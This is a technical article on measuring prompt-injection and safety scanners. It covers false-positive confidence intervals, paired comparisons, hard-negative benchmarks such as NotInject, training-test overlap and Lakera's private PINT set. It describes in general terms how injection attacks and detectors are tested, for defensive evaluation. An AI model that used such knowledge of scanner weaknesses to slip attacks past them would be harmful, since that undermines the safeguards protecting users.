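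Comparing several scanners requires more benign prompts, because each scanner has its own chance of exceeding the limit. To have 95% confidence that none of ten scanners has a false-positive rate above 1%, a team needs 528 prompts, compared with 299 for one scanner.

The rule holds only if the validation prompts are independent and come from the same source as future traffic, so 300 variations on one customer question do not count as 300 independent prompts. The summariser's developer, who wanted a 0.1% limit, would need at least 2,995 harmless web pages of the kind users submit, and would have to check that none contained an injection.

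After launch, the developer can watch for a change in traffic without labelling anything. The share of inputs that the scanner flags includes both attacks and false alarms, so the false-positive rate cannot be higher than

share flagged / (1 − base rate)

When attacks are rare, the false-positive rate is almost the same as the share of pages flagged. If the summariser flags 0.15% of pages in a month, its false-positive rate that month was at most about 0.15%. If the share jumps to 2%, either attacks have become much more common or the threshold no longer suits the pages, and a reviewer can tell which by reading a few dozen flagged pages.

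## How the size, prompts and labels of a benchmark change the scores

Fixing the threshold before the test removes one cause of inflated scores, but the measured rates still depend on which prompts the test contains, where they came from and how they were labelled.

### Sampling error

In the first test by Palit and Woods, Lakera Guard flagged 7 of the 121 benign prompts, which they report as a false-positive rate of 5.7%. Another 121 prompts of the same kind would probably give a different count. A confidence interval gives the range of true rates that are compatible with the count. The exact version, the Clopper–Pearson interval, comes straight from the binomial distribution. For k false alarms among n benign prompts, the 95% interval has these limits:

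- at the lower limit, the chance of k or more false alarms is 2.5%;
- at the upper limit, the chance of k or fewer false alarms is 2.5%.

For 7 false positives out of 121, the interval runs from 2.4% to 11.6%. If 1% of prompts were attacks and Lakera Guard's recall were exactly the measured 50.1%, its precision could be anywhere from about 4% to 18%.

LangKit's canary scanner raised no false alarms on the same prompts. The familiar plus-or-minus formula would give it an interval from 0% to 0%, which is absurd. With the exact method, if the true false-positive rate is x, the chance of no false alarms in 121 independent prompts is (1 − x)¹²¹. That chance falls to 5% when

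x = 1 − 0.05^(1/121) = 2.4%

A scanner that makes no errors on 121 prompts could therefore still have a true error rate of up to about 2.4%, the one-sided 95% limit. A two-sided 95% interval leaves only 2.5% in the upper tail, so its upper limit is 3.0%. Dividing 3 by the number of prompts gives a quick estimate of the one-sided limit.

The canary scanner had the highest F1 of the nine scanners at a base rate of 1%, but only because its false-positive rate was zero. At a rate of 2.4%, its F1 would fall from 0.230 to 0.073, about half of Lakera Guard's.

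These intervals assume the prompts are independent draws from one source. Palit and Woods wrote nearly all their benign prompts themselves, so the intervals apply to other prompts they might have written. The rate on a customer's traffic could fall well outside these intervals.

### Comparing two scanners prompt by prompt

Lakera Guard and the canary scanner were tested on the same prompts, so only the prompts that one flags and the other lets through provide evidence about which has the lower rate. Comparing their intervals (2.4% to 11.6% for Lakera Guard, 0% to 3.0% for the canary scanner) ignores this pairing, so the overlap doesn't show that the test is too small to separate them.

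The canary scanner flagged no benign prompts and Lakera Guard flagged seven, so Lakera Guard was wrong in all seven of their disagreements. If the true false-positive rates were equal, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, and the chance of all seven going the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁷, or 1.6%. This is fairly strong evidence that Lakera Guard has the higher false-positive rate on prompts of this kind.

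Usually both scanners make some errors, and their totals don't show how often they disagreed. Suppose scanner A catches 160 of 200 attacks and scanner B catches 150. Both of these invented sets of results fit those totals:

| | First case | Second case |
|---|---|---|
| Both catch the attack | 148 | 120 |
| Only A catches it | 12 | 40 |
| Only B catches it | 2 | 30 |
| Neither catches it | 38 | 10 |

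The separate intervals are the same in both cases, about 74% to 85% for A and 68% to 81% for B. In the first case, A wins 12 of the 14 disagreements. The chance of a split at least that uneven, in either direction, is

2 × (1 + 14 + 91) / 2¹⁴ = 1.3%

where 1, 14 and 91 are the numbers of ways in which B could win none, one or two. In the second case, A wins 40 of 70, and the chance is about 28%. A's lead of ten attacks is good evidence in the first case and weak evidence in the second.

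This is McNemar's test, and it needs each scanner's verdict on every prompt. Those verdicts also show whether two scanners would work well together. In *WAInjectBench* (2025), which tests detectors on attacks against web-browsing agents, an ensemble of detectors caught many more attacks of some types than the best single detector. But the ensemble's false-positive rate was nearly the sum of its members' rates, because they tended to flag different benign texts.

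### One training pool and three outside tests

In *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, Akinrele and Gowda measured how much results change when the prompts come from a different source. They trained detectors on only 694 prompts from one pool, then tested them on a held-out part of that pool and on three outside datasets. The pool combines two collections of harmful requests, AdvBench and JailbreakBench, with the Deepset injection dataset. JailbreakBench and Deepset also supply benign prompts.

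Half the prompts in each outside set are attacks:

- The first set has 768 prompts, with harmful requests from HarmBench and ordinary instructions from Alpaca.
- The second has 678 prompts, with injections from a public dataset and harmless prompts from NotInject that look like attacks.
- The third has 3,986 prompts from Qualifire, a standard injection benchmark.

The researchers removed prompts that the pool shared with the outside sets.

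The simplest detector uses TF-IDF, which weights words and word pairs by how distinctive they are. A second version adds flags for phrases typical of attacks, such as references to the system prompt. Another detector uses embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers. It also has hand-written rules for signs of an attack, such as an attempt to override earlier instructions. The researchers also fine-tuned the small language models RoBERTa and DeBERTa. The table shows selected results as the average macro-F1 and standard deviation over three random splits of the pool.

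| Detector | Same pool | HarmBench and Alpaca | Injections and NotInject | Qualifire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.595 ± 0.062 | 0.496 ± 0.039 | 0.808 ± 0.056 | 0.673 ± 0.024 |
| TF-IDF with flags | 0.642 ± 0.051 | 0.563 ± 0.035 | 0.621 ± 0.158 | 0.589 ± 0.052 |
| Embeddings with rules | 0.843 ± 0.014 | 0.726 ± 0.016 | 0.645 ± 0.036 | 0.730 ± 0.009 |
| RoBERTa | 0.954 ± 0.035 | 0.748 ± 0.027 | 0.636 ± 0.055 | 0.643 ± 0.042 |
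| DeBERTa | 0.935 ± 0.030 | 0.753 ± 0.042 | 0.731 ± 0.058 | 0.637 ± 0.031 |

Each outside set has a different winner: DeBERTa on HarmBench and Alpaca, TF-IDF on the NotInject set, and embeddings with rules on Qualifire. DeBERTa beats a hybrid of RoBERTa and the rules by only 0.003, and the winner on Qualifire beats another hybrid by only 0.004. Both margins are smaller than the variation between splits. TF-IDF's lead of 0.077 over DeBERTa is more convincing.

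It is also the strangest result, because TF-IDF had the lowest macro-F1 of all the detectors on its own pool. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that the attacks in the NotInject set are worded so overtly that simple word counts can detect them. Adding the phrase flags improved TF-IDF on its own pool but cut its recall on the NotInject set, at a 1% false-positive rate, from 23.2% to 1.1%. The flags probably matched NotInject's harmless prompts too.

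The standard deviations reflect variation from training on different splits, not the sampling error described above, because the outside prompts were the same each time. DeBERTa's recall at a 5% false-positive rate on the NotInject set averaged 60%, with a standard deviation of 37 percentage points, so a single training run could have produced a very high or a very low recall.

LLM Guard's PromptInjection scanner, the study's off-the-shelf baseline, had a macro-F1 of 0.72 on Qualifire, almost as high as the winner's. On the NotInject set it scored 0.45, below the 0.50 expected from labelling each prompt by coin toss. It caught no attacks there at a 1% false-positive rate, which allows three false alarms among the 339 benign prompts, and one attack in 339 at a 5% rate.

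The two sets differ in their attacks as well as their hard negatives. Separate false-positive and recall figures for the same classifier show that both differences affect the scores.

### NotInject and hard negatives

A hard negative is a benign prompt that looks like an attack. *InjecGuard* (Li and Liu, 2024) introduced the NotInject benchmark to measure how often scanners flag such prompts because of individual words. In one example, a user asks whether it is safe to ignore a warning in some code.

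The researchers ranked words by frequency in a collection of attacks and a collection of benign prompts, and picked out those that ranked much higher among the attacks. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, and three security experts then removed words that had little to do with attacks. GPT-4o-mini wrote harmless sentences containing one, two or three of the remaining words, with 113 for each number. The model then checked the sentences, and the researchers reviewed all 339 by hand.

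The table compares NotInject with two other sources of benign prompts, WildGuard (a safety benchmark) and PINT (Lakera's private test set). The false-positive rates are calculated from the accuracies Li and Liu published. The last two columns give recall on the attacks in PINT and BIPIA.

| Scanner | FPR, NotInject | FPR, WildGuard | FPR, PINT | Recall, PINT | Recall, BIPIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
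| PromptGuard | 99.1% | 93.3% | 53.1% | 94.2% | 100.0% |
| Protect AI v2 | 43.4% | 24.8% | 2.8% | 88.5% | 8.7% |
| Lakera Guard | 12.4% | 17.4% | 0.8% | 96.4% | 12.0% |
| InjecGuard | 12.7% | 23.9% | 4.6% | 86.4% | 68.3% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.3% | 4.8% | 4.8% | 16.9% | 39.7% |

LLM Guard uses Protect AI v2, which flagged 43.4% of NotInject's benign prompts but only 2.8% of PINT's. On NotInject, it flagged 24% of the prompts with one trigger word and 54% of those with three. Its recall also varied, from 88.5% on PINT to 8.7% on BIPIA, so changing the attacks can affect the scores as much as changing the benign prompts.

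None of the NotInject rates is an estimate of everyday false alarms, because Li and Liu chose the words for their tendency to cause them. To estimate the everyday rate, a developer also needs to know h, the share of benign traffic that resembles NotInject:

everyday FPR = h × (FPR on hard negatives) + (1 − h) × (FPR on other benign prompts)

Protect AI v2 would have a false-positive rate of 3.2% on everyday traffic if 1% of benign prompts were like NotInject's and the rest were like PINT's benign prompts. The rate would be about 7% if 10% were like NotInject's. However, some of PINT's benign prompts are also hard negatives. A security company's help desk would receive a much larger share of prompts like NotInject's than a recipe site would.

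Hard negatives can still reveal a fault that an average conceals. A scanner with a low overall false-positive rate may repeatedly block the same few users, such as programmers who ask about system prompts. But a NotInject score needs to be reported with recall. Every prompt in NotInject is benign, so a program that flags nothing scores 100%, although Li and Liu describe 50% accuracy as random guessing. Llama Guard 3 scores close to 100% but misses most of the injections it is tested on.

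Developers can also train a scanner to pass this kind of test. Li and Liu fed their first model each item in its vocabulary separately, noted which ones it classified as attacks, and had GPT-4o-mini write 1,000 harmless training sentences using those items. Retraining with these sentences cut the false-positive rate on NotInject from 35.7% to 12.7%. Li and Liu did not train on NotInject itself and present the method as needing no such dataset, but GPT-4o-mini wrote both sets of sentences from the same instructions, with one, two or three trigger words in each. On PINT's hard negatives, which came from elsewhere, the rate fell only from 12.1% to 8.9%.

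*PIDS-Bench* found a similar pattern. Training on hand-picked hard negatives nearly eliminated false alarms on similar test prompts but left most of those on security-related prompts from public text collections. One detector with an F1 above 0.98 on its own test split flagged about a third of these outside prompts. Changing the threshold did not let any of the three detectors trained for the benchmark combine an F1 of at least 0.95 with a false-positive rate of 10% or less on the outside prompts. *PIDS-Bench* describes these as stress tests that do not estimate the false-positive rate in deployment.

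### Overlap between training and test data

A detector may do well on a test because its training data contained the same prompts or similar ones. PIGuard's training data, for example, included BIPIA inputs, which may explain some of its high recall on BIPIA. Near-copies are harder to find and remove than exact duplicates. *PIDS-Bench* keeps prompts derived from the same original in one split. Goehausen and Sousa cross-validated their Gate detector a second time, keeping each group of prompts with the same parent or nearly the same wording in one fold. The difference from the ordinary cross-validation shows how much near-copies improve the score.

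Prompts with the same label can share a style that reveals the label, even if they have no wording in common. *WAInjectBench* includes image captions among its test items. To prevent detectors from recognising malicious captions by their style, it rewrote the benign ones with the same captioning model that had produced the malicious ones.

A stricter test holds out a whole dataset from training. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin assembled 18 public datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained classifiers on the internal activations of language models. With ordinary cross-validation, where training and test prompts come from the same datasets, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 0.996. When Fomin held out each dataset in turn and trained on the rest, the AUC over all the held-out prompts was 0.912. Across four language models, the AUC fell by 8.0 to 16.5 percentage points.

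Six of the datasets have official test splits, which allow a comparison of accuracy:

| Dataset | Share of attacks | Trained on the same dataset | Dataset held out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jayavibhav | 50% | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Mosscap | 100% | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Qualifire | 40% | 95.8% | 77.8% |
| Enron emails | 0% | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| Deepset | 37% | 80.2% | 77.7% |
| Safeguard | 30% | 97.9% | 96.7% |

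The false-positive rate on the Enron emails, which are all benign, rose from 0.8% to 17.4%. That difference matters a great deal to anyone planning to scan email. The two columns use different samples from each dataset, but sampling error could not produce gaps of 17 to 25 points on thousands of prompts.

Fomin suspects that the classifiers partly learn to recognise which dataset a prompt comes from. Several of the datasets contain only attacks or only benign prompts, so recognising the source is enough to get the label right. A separate classifier trained to identify the source was correct 96.6% of the time. This is probably only part of the explanation, because removing 14 features that depended on particular datasets barely changed the AUC, and the gap was still 12.5 points among five datasets with both labels.

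A held-out dataset better shows how a scanner performs on new prompts, but one such result is not enough, because recall can differ greatly between classifiers. On InjecAgent, a set of injections in tool outputs, the classifier for Llama 3.1 8B caught 98.9% of the attacks, while the one for a small Qwen model caught none.

Recall on any fixed set, held out or not, overstates protection against attackers who adapt their prompts until one gets through.

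### What counts as unsafe

A test also needs a rule for turning each scanner's output into "flagged" or "not flagged". Qwen Guard, one of the 14 models in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues, has three labels: safe, unsafe and controversial. The researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe, and they also report the results of counting it as safe. The false-positive rates are calculated from their other figures.

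| "Controversial" counts as | Recall | Precision | F1 | FPR (calculated) | Rank by recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 46.75% | 89.12% | 0.613 | 6.9% | 10th |
| Unsafe | 83.97% | 68.79% | 0.756 | 46.0% | 1st |

Qwen Guard's output is identical in both rows. It has the highest recall of the 14 models if "controversial" counts as unsafe, and the highest precision and lowest false-positive rate if "controversial" counts as safe. In the second case, it would have higher recall and a lower false-positive rate than ShieldGemma, Llama Guard and GPT-OSS Safeguard, the models that Harsh and colleagues criticise for missing too much.

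They justify their choice by the gain in recall, but the counts behind the table make it look less attractive. Qwen Guard labelled about 30,200 texts controversial. According to the benchmark, roughly 16,150 of these were unsafe and 14,050 were safe, so 53% were unsafe, slightly below the 54.7% for the whole benchmark. The controversial label still carries some information, since only 41% of all the texts that Qwen Guard did not label unsafe outright were unsafe according to the benchmark. But an application that blocked every controversial text would block almost as many safe ones as unsafe ones.

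The researchers reject a three-way result on the grounds that production systems must either block or allow a text, but an application can also, for example, send controversial texts to a slower check. The two rows are best read as two operating points of one scanner, and a fair table would include both.

Harsh and colleagues also left out predictions that ended in an error. An application still has to block the text or let it through when that happens, so a model that often fails to return a usable answer will do worse in practice than in this benchmark.

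The true labels involve a similar choice. Most of them depend on the 0.5 toxicity cut-off for RealToxicityPrompts, which the researchers applied to the highest of seven scores from Perspective API, an automated classifier. Raising the cut-off from 0.3 to 0.7 increases Qwen Guard's recall from 71.2% to 92.3% and lowers its precision from 96.5% to 33.8%, again without any change in its output. Recall rises because the higher cut-off leaves only the most blatant texts in the unsafe group.

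Small changes in the cut-off matter because many texts score close to it. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.6 reduces the unsafe share of the benchmark from 79.3% to 32.0%, so nearly half of the texts score between the two. For these texts, a scanner's "error" may only be a mild disagreement with another classifier.

Harsh and colleagues defend the 0.5 cut-off by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own results F1 peaks at 0.4 for all five models shown. Even if F1 did peak at 0.5, the argument would be weak, because a high score for the scanners is no evidence that the labels are right.

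All the safe texts come from RealToxicityPrompts, which the researchers acknowledge may bias the results. Every false-positive rate in the benchmark therefore covers only one kind of text, labelled safe by one automated score. It is weak evidence of how often a model would block a customer's question about a late delivery. The unsafe texts are more varied, and recall varies with their source. Qwen Guard caught 80.0% of the unsafe texts from RealToxicityPrompts and 94.8% of those from BeaverTails, which people had labelled, but only 54.5% of the forbidden requests in StrongREJECT. Three of the other models in the top five caught all of the StrongREJECT requests, as did Nemotron Safety, so a benchmark with more of these requests could have ranked a different model first.

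### Reporting rules that make scores comparable

IBM's Granite Guardian ranks fifth by recall in the benchmark by Harsh and colleagues. According to IBM Research's *IBM's safety checkers top a new AI benchmark*, versions of Granite Guardian held the top three places on GuardBench's leaderboard. The two benchmarks use different datasets and rank different sets of models, so the results do not conflict, though a buyer who saw both rankings in one table could easily think they did.

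Mozilla has a rule to prevent such tables. Its any-guardrail software runs many different guardrails, and the documentation page *Benchmarks & Model Cards* explains that every published score belongs to a "comparison cohort". Two scores are comparable only if they have the same dataset and revision, label mapping, metric, threshold policy and harness, meaning the program that ran the test. The software never lines up scores from different cohorts. Each field prevents a particular mistake:

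| Field | Example of scores that do not belong together |
|---|---|
| Dataset revision | Results on two releases of ToxicChat |
| Label mapping | Qwen Guard with "controversial" as safe and as unsafe |
| Metric | An AUC in a column of F1 scores |
| Threshold policy | The best F1 at any threshold and F1 at 0.5 |
| Harness | A vendor's published figure and Mozilla's own measurement |

A missing score appears as a dash, not as zero. Some zeros in the PromptShield results mean that no threshold met the target, and a dash would have been clearer there. Each score also has a source and may have a warning that the guardrail was trained on the test data.

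The rule is good, but it works only if people fill in the fields properly. Mozilla's page for *PIGuard* lists the revision of every dataset as "unspecified". It reports a false-positive rate of 0.0842105 on NotInject, which no whole number of false alarms among 339 prompts can produce. Eight false alarms among 95 prompts gives exactly that rate, so Mozilla probably used a sample. The 95% interval for 8 out of 95 runs from about 4% to 16%, which includes the 12.7% that Li and Liu measured. Without the sample size, a reader comparing the two rates might conclude that the scanner had improved.

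The contamination warnings on that page are also questionable. NotInject has one, although Li and Liu did not train on it. The Deepset and BIPIA results have none, although the training data included 546 prompts from Deepset's dataset and 1,116 from BIPIA's training set. The test prompts may differ from the training prompts, but they come from the same sources, and *When Benchmarks Lie* shows how much that can raise scores.

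Mozilla's fields do not include the size of the test or the errors behind the score. A benchmark should therefore also publish:

- the number of attacks and benign prompts from each source, with the number flagged in each group;
- every scanner's verdict on every prompt, so that others can make paired comparisons;
- separate results for hard negatives and ordinary benign prompts;
- any training data known to come from the same sources as the test.

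### PINT, a private test set

Publishing a benchmark's prompts makes it easy for developers to train on them, so overfitting is a reasonable concern. Lakera keeps its Prompt Injection Test (PINT) private. But Lakera's *Assessing GenAI Security Solutions in the Wild with PINT* goes too far in arguing that developers have overfitted to all the public benchmarks so badly that the results are uninformative, since Protect AI v2 and Lakera Guard both do badly on BIPIA, which is public.

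The first version has 3,007 English inputs. The attacks come from public datasets and from Lakera's own collection, part of which came from players of its hacking game, Gandalf. The benign inputs consist of hard negatives, real messages to chatbots and public documents. Lakera says it will never directly train Lakera Guard on any of the inputs.

In every row of Li and Liu's results, the overall PINT score is the plain average of recall on the attacks and accuracy on the benign inputs:

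PINT score = ½ × recall + ½ × (1 − FPR)

The score gives the benign and malicious groups equal weight, so flagging everything or flagging nothing scores 50%. Protect AI v2, with 88.5% recall and a 2.8% false-positive rate, scores 92.9%. An injection detector from Deepset scores 57.7% despite flagging 83% of the benign inputs. The ratio of benign to malicious inputs has no effect on the score, although Lakera says it closely matches what it sees in the real world. At a base rate of 1%, one missed attack lowers the score as much as 99 false alarms, which is also true of the BELLS score.

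Keeping PINT private also means that outsiders cannot check the labels or see which prompts a scanner got wrong. They have to trust Lakera, which sells one of the products under test. Lakera Guard may have an advantage even without training on PINT, because Lakera collected some of the attacks itself. Competitors may have trained on some of the public attacks. Lakera has offered access to researchers who ask for it, and says it can issue new versions if developers start to overfit to the test. Scores from different versions would then need to be reported separately.

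A scanner can score well on one test set and poorly on another. In Li and Liu's comparison, Lakera Guard had the highest PINT score, 97.8%, but caught only 12% of the attacks in BIPIA.
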